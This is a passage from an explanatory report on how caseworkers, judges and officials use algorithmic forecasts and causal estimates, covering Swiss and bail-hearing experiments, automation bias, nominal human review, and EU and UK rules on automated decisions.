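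At the first meeting, the caseworker answered questions about the client's motivation, job search and salary expectations, and gave their own forecast of how long the client would be unemployed. For a random half of clients, the computer then displayed the system's forecast. About three months later, the caseworker was asked for an updated forecast. Arni and Körtner could compare what caseworkers believed before they saw the advice with what they did afterwards. This comparison was impossible in the SAPS trial.

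Caseworkers found the questionnaire slow and repetitive, and largely refused to complete it until their supervisors made it almost compulsory. Arni and Körtner analyse the period from October 2013 to February 2014, when about 90% of cases were taking part. Their sample has 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers. The caseworkers saw the forecast for 1,572 of the jobseekers but not for the other 1,611.

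The statistical forecasts explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were actually unemployed, while the caseworkers' own forecasts explained 3.3%. *Die Rolle von Erwartungshaltungen in der Stellensuche und der RAV-Beratung* (Arni and Schiprowski, 2015), the official report on the project, gives one reason the statistical forecasts did so poorly. When the researchers built the model, 90% of the people in their data were still unemployed, and nobody had been observed for more than about 140 days. The researchers filled in the missing durations using similar people from earlier years. On those partly filled-in data, the forecasts had seemed to correct caseworkers in the right direction in 69% to 90% of cases, depending on the client's age, sex and language region.

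In practice the figure was about 60%, which is less impressive than it sounds. Caseworkers underestimated the length of unemployment by an average of 82 days, so a forecast would often have corrected them in the right direction just by being longer than theirs. They still described 66% of the forecasts as realistic.

### More meetings for clients with short forecasts

National guidelines recommended a meeting once or twice a month for people who faced some obstacles to finding work, and at least once every two months for people who should find work easily. A short forecast should therefore have meant fewer meetings. Arni and Körtner looked at whether each client had a second meeting within 30 days and whether they left unemployment for a job within three months. Their estimates imply the following effects of showing the caseworker the forecast, in percentage points:

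| Forecast | Second meeting within 30 days | In a job within three months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 90 days | +5.9 | +6.6 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| More than 180 days | −1.5 | −0.7 |

The differences between the top two rows, 7.0 points for meetings and 7.4 for jobs, are statistically significant. Showing the forecasts had no clear effect on how often caseworkers imposed sanctions, assigned programmes or raised the number of job applications they required. After twelve months, the difference in employment between clients with short and medium forecasts was no longer significant. The faster exits did not seem to lead to worse jobs, since later earnings and the share of people who became unemployed again were similar whether or not the caseworker had seen the forecast.

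The extra attention did not necessarily go to people who would have found work quickly anyway. When caseworkers did not see the forecasts, clients with short forecasts were no more likely to find a job within three months than those with medium ones. To a large extent, then, the caseworkers were responding to a label that meant little. But their own forecasts were more informative, and the increase in meetings was largest when the caseworker had also expected a short spell of unemployment. Adding up Arni and Körtner's estimates gives the change in the chance of an early second meeting for each combination, again in percentage points:

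| Caseworker's own forecast | System: up to 90 days | System: 91 to 180 days | System: more than 180 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 90 days | +12.9 | +5.5 | −3.6 |
| 91 to 180 days | 0.0 | −7.0 | −0.5 |
| More than 180 days | +5.9 | −2.2 | +0.4 |

Most of these figures are imprecise because each cell covers only some of the clients. Still, clients whom both the caseworker and the system expected to be unemployed for a long time got almost nothing extra (+0.4), while those whom both expected to find work quickly got the most, which is hard to reconcile with the project's aim.

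The system's forecasts changed the caseworkers' stated beliefs much less than their behaviour. In the 1,174 cases where the caseworker gave both an initial and an updated forecast, seeing the system's forecast made only a modest difference to the update, mostly when the system's forecast was short. By the time of the update, though, caseworkers had also had about three months to see how the job search was going.

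### Fear of blame

Arni and Körtner argue that displaying the system's forecast created a new incentive for caseworkers. A familiar explanation for this behaviour is cream-skimming, in which staff concentrate on easy cases to make their results look good. But caseworkers can identify easy cases without a forecast, and when they did not see one, they held no more early meetings with clients they themselves expected to find work quickly.

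Half of the performance index for Swiss employment offices depends on how quickly people return to work. In an earlier survey, 23% of caseworkers had written targets linked to the index, and another 57% had no formal targets but discussed their performance with a supervisor. If a client stays unemployed for a long time, the caseworker can usually say that the case was hard, but this is less convincing if the computer predicted that the client would find work in 75 days.

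Arni and Körtner express this as a mathematical model. Suppose a supervisor blames the caseworker when unemployment lasts longer than κ × p, where p is the displayed forecast and κ is the leeway the supervisor allows. If the caseworker expects the client to be unemployed for b days without extra help, the effort needed to avoid blame is:

e = 1 − κp / b

Here e is the share by which extra help must shorten unemployment. A result of zero or less means no extra help is needed. In a hypothetical example, the supervisor allows 20% more than the forecast, so κ is 1.2.

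| Forecast (p) | Limit (κp) | Caseworker expects (b) | Reduction needed (e) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 days | 90 days | 100 days | 10% |
| 75 days | 90 days | 250 days | 64% |
| 200 days | 240 days | 100 days | None |

In the first row, an early second meeting might save the ten days. In the second, the caseworker would have to save 160 days and may decide that blame is unavoidable. In the third, the caseworker is already safe from blame. The incentive to hold an early meeting is strongest when a client is close to the limit, which fits the large increase in meetings when the caseworker and the system both predicted a short spell.

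The model assumes that supervisors see the forecasts and judge caseworkers by them. Arni and Körtner present no direct evidence that supervisors in Fribourg did so, and other explanations are possible. A caseworker who already thought a client would soon find work may have taken a short forecast as confirmation that one more meeting would be enough. Arni and Körtner acknowledge that they do not know which clients caseworkers thought would respond best to help. Fear of blame also doesn't easily explain why early meetings became 7 points less likely when both forecasts were between 91 and 180 days. Caseworkers have limited time, so some of the extra meetings may have replaced early meetings with these clients.

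It is also debatable whether the caseworkers did anything wrong. The forecasts predicted which clients would be unemployed for a long time, but not which would benefit from another meeting. If meetings help people with good prospects more, giving those people more meetings is an effective way to get clients into work, even if it neglects the people the project was supposed to help. In their 2015 report, Arni and Schiprowski presented much the same results more favourably, as evidence that even inaccurate forecasts could help people find jobs sooner. They also said policymakers should first decide which clients such a tool was for and how to act on its forecasts.

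### What a check of the model would have missed

| | SAPS, 2005 | Fribourg, 2013–14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | Estimated months of stable work under each programme | Predicted days of unemployment |
| How caseworkers saw it | By looking up the client on a website | On screen, after a near-compulsory questionnaire |
| Who was randomised | Caseworkers | Each caseworker's clients |
| Effect on caseworkers | None found | More early meetings for clients with short forecasts |
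| Effect on employment | None found | Faster exits for those clients, with no clear difference after a year |

The Fribourg caseworkers were shown the forecast, while those in the SAPS trial had to look up the estimates. The decisions also differed, since arranging an extra meeting is a smaller step than sending someone on a months-long programme. The comparison therefore doesn't show that caseworkers ignore causal estimates and respond to forecasts.

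Methods of random assignment also have different weaknesses. Fribourg used what *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls an interleaved design, in which the same person makes some decisions with the algorithm and some without it. This removes differences between caseworkers from the comparison, but a caseworker can apply ideas from one client to another or shift time between clients. If caseworkers made time for the extra meetings by seeing less of the clients whose forecasts were hidden, the trial overstates the effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) shows how much the design can matter. In a simulation of judges who received predictions for some defendants, distributing the same cases differently among the judges changed the measured effect by up to ten times for non-white women,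 but hardly at all for white men.

An auditor could have studied the SAPS model's data, assumptions and treatment of uncertainty without discovering that caseworkers did not read most clients' estimates. The website's access log would have shown this immediately. Counting how often caseworkers made the recommended choice would have been misleading. They chose the top recommendation for 12% of clients, so the auditor might have reported that they followed the advice about one time in eight. Only the comparison with caseworkers who had no access shows that the advice probably did not influence these choices.

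In Fribourg, checking the forecasts against later cases would have revealed a serious fault, because they were barely related to what happened. But their accuracy was not the reason that clients with short forecasts got more meetings. The average effect on meetings, an insignificant 0.9 percentage points, hid this pattern. To find it, an auditor would have had to compare clients whose forecasts the caseworker saw with clients whose forecasts stayed hidden, separately for short, medium and long forecasts. If Arni and Körtner are right about blame, a more accurate model could make the problem worse, because supervisors would have more reason to trust its forecasts when they judge their staff.

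## When does the person stop being a check on the model?

The Swiss caseworkers who ignored their estimates still made their own decisions. An official can fail in the opposite way, by accepting every estimate. Rehill and Biddle concede that the model then has direct power, although nobody formally delegated that power. If a ministry closes its training course to every group with a low estimated effect, the model's estimates in practice determine who is eligible, even if a director signs each closure.

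Rehill and Biddle attribute such deference to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a technical system's output. In their account, people who do not understand how a tool works can become falsely confident in its advice. They may follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

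### Do people defer to algorithms?

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) ran an experiment based on American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. They trained a model on records of released defendants, 29.8% of whom were rearrested or missed a court date. Then 554 online workers each read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated how likely each one was to be rearrested or miss a court date. A random group also saw the model's prediction. The cases were old, so Green and Chen knew the outcomes and could pay workers for accuracy.

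| | People without the score | People with the score | Model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (1 is perfect) | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| Share of law-abiding defendants rated high-risk | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The score helped people, but they would have done better by copying it. To measure how far it moved them, Green and Chen calculated:

influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) / (score − average estimate without it)

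This is the same quantity as k in the updating formula. It averaged 0.61, so people moved about three-fifths of the way to the score, but they could not tell when to defer. Their ratings of the model's accuracy were not clearly related to its actual accuracy on their cases, and the more confident people were in their own predictions, the worse they did.

The score also influenced people's estimates differently for Black and white defendants, although the model did not use race. Its influence was about 0.6 for both groups when it was lower than people's unaided estimates, but 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants when it was higher. People therefore raised their estimates more readily for Black defendants, which testing the model alone would not have revealed.

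Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) distinguish automation bias from selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In their Dutch experiments, participants assessed teachers and saw a prediction of one teacher's performance, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert in any of the three experiments (605, 904 and 1,345 participants). In the second, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, whose participants were civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits, which may have made them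 more alert.

These results do not show that people examine algorithmic advice carefully, because people can defer too much to experts as well. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with a larger difference between human and machine advice. Teachers reviewed a pupil's work alongside a deliberately wrong mark, attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. According to Silicon Canals, an online magazine, the 1,339 participants were working teachers in Greece. Some saw work that deserved an eight and others work that deserved a two, but the suggested mark was always five.

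Goulas and colleagues measured the gap between each teacher's corrected mark and the fair mark. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that for harsh marks this gap was 22% larger when the mark carried an AI label. For generous marks the label made no significant difference. The teachers were reviewing work in their own subject and could have found the fair mark by counting correct answers.

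Professionals can also override a system often and still miss its faults. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, asked about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a system designed to be fair, and others used one that discriminated. Participants followed the advice 55% of the time in both groups, so their review did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final choices. According to the European Commission, participants said in interviews that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

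Other evidence is more favourable to human review. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested online workers who had no knowledge of the task and no stake in it. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none.

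*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines a real American child abuse hotline where the software sometimes displayed wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Judges can be even more resistant to a tool's advice. Green and Chen cite a study of Kentucky, which began requiring judges to consider risk assessments in 2011. The tool recommended immediate release without a bail payment for 90% of defendants, but the share judges released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back.

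An older meta-analysis, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites, found that wrong advice from medical software made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. If doctors made 20 mistakes in 100 cases without the wrong advice, they would make about 25 with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that how much people over-rely on automated advice appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable they are for the result.

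### Would officials defer to causal estimates?

All of these studies used forecasts, marks or recommendations about individual cases, not causal estimates. A ministry that reads an evaluation usually has weeks to discuss it and several people who can object. It may also have to defend its decision in public, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which accountability to others reduced automation bias. These conditions should make people defer less often than in a twenty-minute online experiment.

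But an official has fewer ways to notice that a causal estimate is wrong. The teachers could work out the fair mark, and a judge eventually learns whether a released defendant came back to court. An official gets no such check on a treatment effect and could rely on biased estimates for a whole career without discovering an error, so experience does little to protect against deference to the model.

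Analysts can defer to the software too. If the analyst trusted the software and the official trusts the analyst, neither has checked the estimate. Rehill and Biddle worry about a "substitution effect", in which researchers use causal machine learning because it is easy, even when experiments or interviews would have given a better answer. An official with a biased estimate may then believe the question is settled, whereas one with no study at least knows that the evidence is missing and can ask jobseekers about the course.

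The experiments therefore show that having the final say does not make a person good at spotting errors, but they leave open how often officials miss errors in evaluations.

### Could the search for differences narrow programmes?

An official may question every number a model produces and still let the model determine which question to ask. Rehill and Biddle had this concern in mind when they suggested that using causal forests encourages officials to restrict programmes, though in 2023 they had no evidence for or against this.

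Suppose a place on a course costs as much as one month of unemployment. The course shortens unemployment by 1.4 months for people under 40 and by 1.6 months for older people. Both groups gain more than their places cost, so the estimates give no reason to exclude either. But if the finance ministry asks for a cut, people under 40 become the obvious group to drop because they gain less. Officials who had seen only the average of 1.5 months might have argued against the cut or found the money elsewhere. Rehill and Biddle point out that a programme's budget usually results from earlier political choices, since a government can move money between departments or borrow.

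The concern is weaker where decision-makers already have to choose among people. There were too few of the first COVID-19 vaccines for everyone, so governments had to choose who went first. A tax authority cannot audit every taxpayer either. In such cases a causal model may change who comes first, but it does not introduce the restriction.

Research on predictions makes this kind of framing plausible. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Doleac, 2019) reports that, in real sentencing, a risk score just above the cut-off for "low-risk" raised an offender's chance of incarceration by 6 to 7 percentage points. Offenders just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike, so the label itself seems to have influenced judges. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS talk on joint work with Green, describes experiments in which risk scores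 made people more averse to risk. This suggests that the scores changed what people cared about as well as what they believed.

An evaluation that sorts jobseekers into "high-benefit" and "low-benefit" groups could have a similar effect, even if the groups differ by only two weeks, but this is an inference from risk scores. Canadian evaluators found that employment assistance cost more than it returned but did not recommend closing it, so such estimates do not always lead to cuts.

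In a simple, direct test, researchers could give one random group of officials the average effect of a course, give another group the same average with a breakdown by age, and count how many in each group propose an age limit. Rehill and Biddle find the idea of keeping available information from policymakers alarming. Instead of withholding the breakdown, an analyst could print the cost of a place beside each group's effect and say plainly when every group gains more than that cost.

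### Is the official any easier to inspect than the model?

Even an official who neither defers to the model nor is misled by the framing may be unable to explain the decision accurately. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics often hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. A judge explains a sentence by giving reasons, such as the defendant's record, and nobody asks what happened in the judge's brain. Zerilli and colleagues think that algorithms should be explained in a similar way, and that demanding every detail of their workings is unfair.

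This charge of a double standard is related to Rehill and Biddle's concession that the official may be harder to inspect than the model. Even when officials are sincere, the reasons they give may have had little to do with their decisions.

Participants in Green and Chen's experiment were poor judges of their own accuracy, but they could generally tell how strongly the score had influenced them. An auditor might therefore learn something by asking officials how much they relied on an estimate, and should give less weight to how sure they are that they were right. However, the participants answered straight after the task and had no reason to protect themselves. An official questioned a year later may remember the decision poorly and worry that a candid answer could harm their career.

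In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk gives reasons for treating algorithmic decisions differently from human ones. A person can argue their case to a human official, but automation removes that conversation. A statement about what would have changed an algorithm's decision is also less likely to make sense to the person affected. And people who act on such statements make the algorithm's predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

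These reasons support keeping a person in the decision, but only if those affected can reach that person. A jobseeker can argue with a caseworker in person. Jobseeker A, whom the ministry shut out of the course because of the training estimates, has never met the officials and may not know their names. A would find the closure about as hard to contest as a machine's decision.

Pamuk therefore proposes what she calls a system-level justification. The government would explain, in terms the public can understand, how a decision system distributes benefits and burdens and why that distribution is acceptable by standards set through politics. This would suit A better than a list of the forest's variables or an account of one official's thinking. The ministry would have to explain why it would rather close the course to people like A than improve it for them, and voters could disagree.

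### Can human oversight make a bad system look safe?

Green and Chen call it unrealistic to expect judges to have the final say and know when to rely on risk assessment scores, as supporters of these tools often do when defending them. Green (2022) extended the criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a survey of 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies give a false sense of security. A government can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will supervise it, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

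Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that any human oversight it relies on is effective. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

Green's argument is strongest where a government adds a reviewer to a system that would otherwise decide alone. If the American states had a clerk check the profiling list and approve each letter, the clerk would have little time and no better information than the model. In policy evaluation, the official was already making the decision before the causal model was added as extra evidence. Removing the official would not be safer, and Green does not suggest it.

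His criticism still applies if a ministry uses the official to excuse a weak study. Suppose analysts know that the data lack any measure of motivation, but publish individual estimates anyway because "the decision-maker will use judgement". The official cannot supply the missing variable by judgement alone. A ministry can ask whether it would release the estimates if nobody were going to correct them. If not, it should be able to say which errors the official can correct, and how.

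Requiring public approval for every evaluation would be slow, and would make little sense for a study that only adds to existing evidence. Requiring it is easier to defend when a ministry plans to use estimates routinely to decide who gets a service.

### Policy learning

Policy learning, in which a program computes the eligibility rule, takes the official out of individual decisions. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, in *Bridging the gap*, describe simple versions, such as helping everyone whose expected effect is positive, or ranking people and serving as many as the budget allows. A more elaborate version searches through many possible rules for the one with the highest total value:

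value of a rule = Σ π(xᵢ) · (Γᵢ − c)

Here π(xᵢ) is 1 if the rule gives person i a place and 0 otherwise, Γᵢ is the person's effect score in months of unemployment saved, and c is the cost of a place in the same units. In the following invented example, c is one month.

| Group | People | Average effect | Net value if all get places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority language, under 40 | 300 | 3.0 | +600 |
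| Majority language, 40 or over | 300 | 1.5 | +150 |
| Minority language, under 40 | 100 | 0.8 | −20 |
| Minority language, 40 or over | 100 | 0.5 | −50 |

The program admits both majority groups, rejects both minority groups and reports a value of 750 months. No person reads the table, so nobody considers hiring an interpreter. Rehill and Biddle note that such a program can choose among the options it is given but cannot come up with a new one.

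Group fairness rules now have a purpose again. If the government forbids the program to use a person's language, the program can choose only by age. Admitting the under-40s adds 580 months and admitting the older group adds 100, so it admits everyone. Equal access lowers the total by 70 months, to 680. In real data, a postcode might stand in for language, so the government would also have to compare admission rates between the language groups. Even then, minority speakers would get places on a course that still serves them badly.

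Model transparency also regains its full importance. A rejected jobseeker needs to know the rule and the estimates behind it, because no official considered anything else. If the program searches only for short decision trees, the rule may be much easier to understand than a minister's reasons. But the effect scores still come from a complicated model and include any errors from the study's design.

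A learned rule can also keep people from discovering its mistakes. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues point out that if past policy allowed only certain groups to receive an intervention, its effect on other groups is difficult to assess. Once the program excludes minority speakers, later records include none of them, so nobody would notice if a new instructor made the course work for them.

An official who accepts every estimate produces the same outcomes as a program that applies the estimates automatically, but without a written rule that others can test. Rehill and Biddle would apply the fairness methods for automated systems to this case too. The ministry first has to recognise that the official is accepting every estimate, which is difficult when its own procedures describe the estimates as advisory.

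### Responsibility gaps

Suppose the course did help minority speakers, and the low estimate came from a fault in the model. Then several hundred people lost their places for no good reason. The official relied on the analysts, the analysts relied on a standard software package, and its developers had never heard of the course. A responsibility gap is a harm that no one can fairly be held responsible for, because no one could have known how the system would behave.

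Rehill and Biddle connect these gaps to automation bias. Officials can criticise a model only as far as they understand it, and beyond that point they have to defer to it. The gaps can therefore cause bad decisions, as well as making it hard to assign blame for them. Green and Chen describe a related danger, in which the engineers who build a system and the people who use it each believe the other group is mainly responsible.

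With causal models, someone is often responsible for an error even when it first appears that no one is. If the analysts adjusted for people's current jobs, a competent colleague could have found the mistake in the list of variables, so the analysts are responsible. If nobody recorded motivation, no one could have known how large the resulting error was, but everyone involved could have known there might be one. An official who closes a course on such evidence has taken a risk with other people's prospects and can fairly be held responsible for it. A real gap in responsibility remains when competent analysts could not have found the fault and the official had asked sensible questions.

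Some officials may find the confusion useful. Rehill and Biddle mention the possibility of "hiding behind the computer", where policymakers use a complicated model to disguise an unpopular decision or avoid responsibility for it. A minister who wanted to cut the course anyway can say that the causal forest recommended it. Outsiders would then think the minister had deferred to the model, even though it had no influence on the decision.

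### Signs that a review is nominal

How often officials agree with a model is the easiest thing to count, but it can mislead because an agreement rate alone does not show how often they accept incorrect advice, which Raees and Papangelis (2026) define as over-reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Suppose three officials each review 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision.

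| Official | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Agreement | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80 |
| Checks carefully | 72 | 5 | 77% | 87 |
| Rejects a quarter at random | 60 | 15 | 75% | 65 |

The careful official and the random one agree with the model at almost the same rate, even though the careful official improves on the model and the random one makes the results worse. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment would also have looked independent by this measure, because they rejected 45% of the advice, but they did not prevent discrimination.

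When advice is based on causal estimates, nobody can sort it into right and wrong, so an auditor has to look for less direct signs that the person has stopped checking the model. Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Decisions follow the estimates even when the file contains strong contrary evidence | The official considered that evidence and had reasons to reject it |
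| The written reasons only repeat the model's output | There was no other relevant evidence |
| Officials approve cases faster than anyone could read them | A colleague had already reviewed the file |
| Officials never choose an option that the model did not offer | The law allows no others |
| Decisions change as soon as analysts update the model, although nothing else has changed | The update corrected a serious mistake |
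| Officials need permission to reject an estimate but not to accept it | The ministry wants to prevent favouritism |

Several signs that a review is nominal are more informative together than any one alone. The hotline staff needed permission to override a score and still caught many of the errors, so needing permission does not prove that a review is nominal. But if officials need permission, approve cases in seconds and copy the model's output into the box meant for their reasons, they probably contribute little. Whether the law counts such a review as human involvement is a separate question.

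A ministry can also test its reviewers with a deliberate mistake, as Goulas and colleagues did with the teachers. A careful reader should be able to find the mistake without knowing the true effect. In a training exercise, for example, the briefing could report a large effect for a group of only four people, or list participants' current jobs among their background characteristics. If most reviewers recommend a decision without mentioning the mistake, the ministry should not count on them to catch a similar one in a real evaluation.

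## How do laws and regulators decide how much the model decided?

Laws differ on whether a clerk who approves a computer's list in seconds counts as a human decision-maker. Duties to explain a decision, test the model or hear an appeal often depend on this classification, so lawmakers have had to specify how much a model must contribute to a decision before those duties apply.

Two uses of the same causal forest show how much a law's wording matters. Suppose a ministry sees in the forest's results that a training course does nothing for people over 50, and closes it to them nationwide. Now suppose job centres use the forest to rank claimants by how many months of unemployment the course would save them, and a caseworker approves those at the top of the list. The closure is a general policy, while the ranking settles individual cases.

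### "Solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, treats this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

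European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a decision can count as "solely" automated even if a person is involved, and that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. If any human involvement were enough, an organisation could avoid the rule by having someone approve every result without reviewing it. In 2023 Amsterdam's court of appeal found that Uber's human review of some drivers' dismissals was little more than symbolic.

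The SCHUFA case was harder because the model and the person making the decision belonged to different companies. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. It disclosed her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers make the actual decisions.

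The Court of Justice of the EU disagreed with SCHUFA that only the bank decides. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The Court of Justice held that when a score plays such a "determining role", calculating it is already a decision under Article 22. It reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in people's protection, because the agency would have no duty to disclose how the score came about, and the bank might have that duty but would not have the information.

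On this reading, the answer depends on how the recipients use the score. The judges set no percentage, and the pattern of refusals they relied on would be the same whether a bank checked every file carefully and agreed with SCHUFA or never looked. The score's influence can also be one-sided, since a bad score nearly always prevents a loan but a good one does not guarantee it. The ranking of claimants could work the same way. If caseworkers think hard about the people near the top but never open the files of those at the bottom, the model has decided the cases at the bottom.

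Austria's Supreme Administrative Court considered a very similar system later in December 2023. The country's employment service had built a model that sorts jobseekers into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work, and its advisers had the final say. The court held that the model's output could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined a jobseeker's group, even if an adviser signed off on it. It sent the case back to a lower court.

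The closure is outside Article 22 because officials discussed it and made a rule for everyone over 50 without evaluating any one person's data.

The EU may soon amend Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says they would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states resisted. The Council presidency's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026), keeps the prohibition but adds that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own. In mid-November, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder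 to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) still described the changes as a proposal, so the original Article 22 remains in force.

### What does the person have a right to know?

When Article 22 applies, the GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the EU held that this information must enable the person to understand the decision and challenge it.

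Under the ruling, people must be able to see which of their data went into the decision and how far different data would have changed the result, according to Recent-ECL (2025), a blog on European consumer law. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

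A job centre could meet this standard for the ranking by changing one fact in a rejected claimant's record, rerunning the forest, and telling the claimant how the estimate changed. Suppose the forest estimates that the course would save a 52-year-old claimant 0.8 months, and the last place went to somebody with an estimate of 1.2. The job centre could tell the claimant that the same record with an age of 35 would have produced an estimate of 1.5. Simply sending the claimant the weighted average that produces the forest's estimates would not meet the standard.

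The claimant then knows why the list came out as it did, but not whether 0.8 is a good estimate, because changing the claimant's own data would not reveal that the model leaves out a cause such as motivation.

A correct explanation may be even less useful for the closure. Suppose a computer turns away a 52-year-old under the ministry's new rule, and this counts as an automated decision. The job centre can explain that the course is closed to people over 50 and that a 49-year-old would have got in. This fully describes the logic of the decision without mentioning the forest that led the ministry to adopt the rule.

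Article 22 also gives organisations an incentive to add a genuine reviewer, because they may then no longer have to explain the model's logic. Claimants may therefore learn less about a joint decision than about an automated one, even though a joint decision is harder to reconstruct. The GDPR's wording ("at least in those cases") leaves some room to argue that the duty to explain also covers joint decisions.

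### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means automated evaluation of things such as a person's economic situation, health or behaviour. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

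Once a decision counts as automated, the Act is more permissive than EU law. An organisation may generally make significant decisions automatically if it tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. If the ranking used data on claimants' disabilities and no caseworker was meaningfully involved, the job centre would need explicit consent or a legal basis that meets a public interest test.

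The British and EU tests can produce different results for the same office. If caseworkers spend ten minutes on every file and, after honest thought, follow the ranking 98% of the time, the ranking probably plays a determining role under the SCHUFA ruling, but the caseworkers' involvement may well be meaningful under the British Act. If they instead reject a quarter of the recommendations at random because their manager wants to see some disagreement, the ranking no longer determines every outcome, but their involvement would not be meaningful.

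Neither test is easy to apply from outside, because agreement rates are ambiguous and careful thought leaves few traces.

### The EU AI Act looks at the intended purpose

The EU's AI Act starts from a system's purpose. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assigning people to vocational training institutions and evaluating whether they are eligible for essential public assistance. Ranking people for a training course would probably fall under one of these, but closing a course nationwide is not on the list.

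Whether the Act applies to a model depends partly on the method it uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that not every automated decision-making system is an "AI system" under the Act. Separate Commission guidelines on that definition suggest that some uses of linear and logistic regression fall outside it. A causal forest would probably count as an AI system, but a simple profiling formula like Washington State's might not, even if it affected people's lives far more.

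Article 6(3) exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The system must also meet one of four conditions, as listed by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in earlier decisions but does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

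Adding a human reviewer does not make a system exempt. According to Freshfields, another law firm, the Commission reasons that a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which human oversight does not change. The reviewer's actions can still help show that a system only does preparatory work. But according to Cuatrecasas, the exemption is unavailable when a system is part of a larger one whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual.

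The exemption cannot apply to the ranking, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. A claimant's estimated months saved is an evaluation of that person's economic prospects, and the legal definition of profiling covers such evaluations whether they are causal estimates or forecasts.

The Act also covers a model that is put to a new use. Suppose the ministry's evaluators build the forest to study the course, and a job centre later uses it to rank claimants. The job centre then takes on the legal duties of a provider, the organisation responsible for developing a system and checking that it complies, because it has changed the model's intended purpose. The evaluators would normally have to cooperate and supply technical documentation. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July 2026, exempts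 them if they have clearly stated in advance that nobody should turn their model into a high-risk system.

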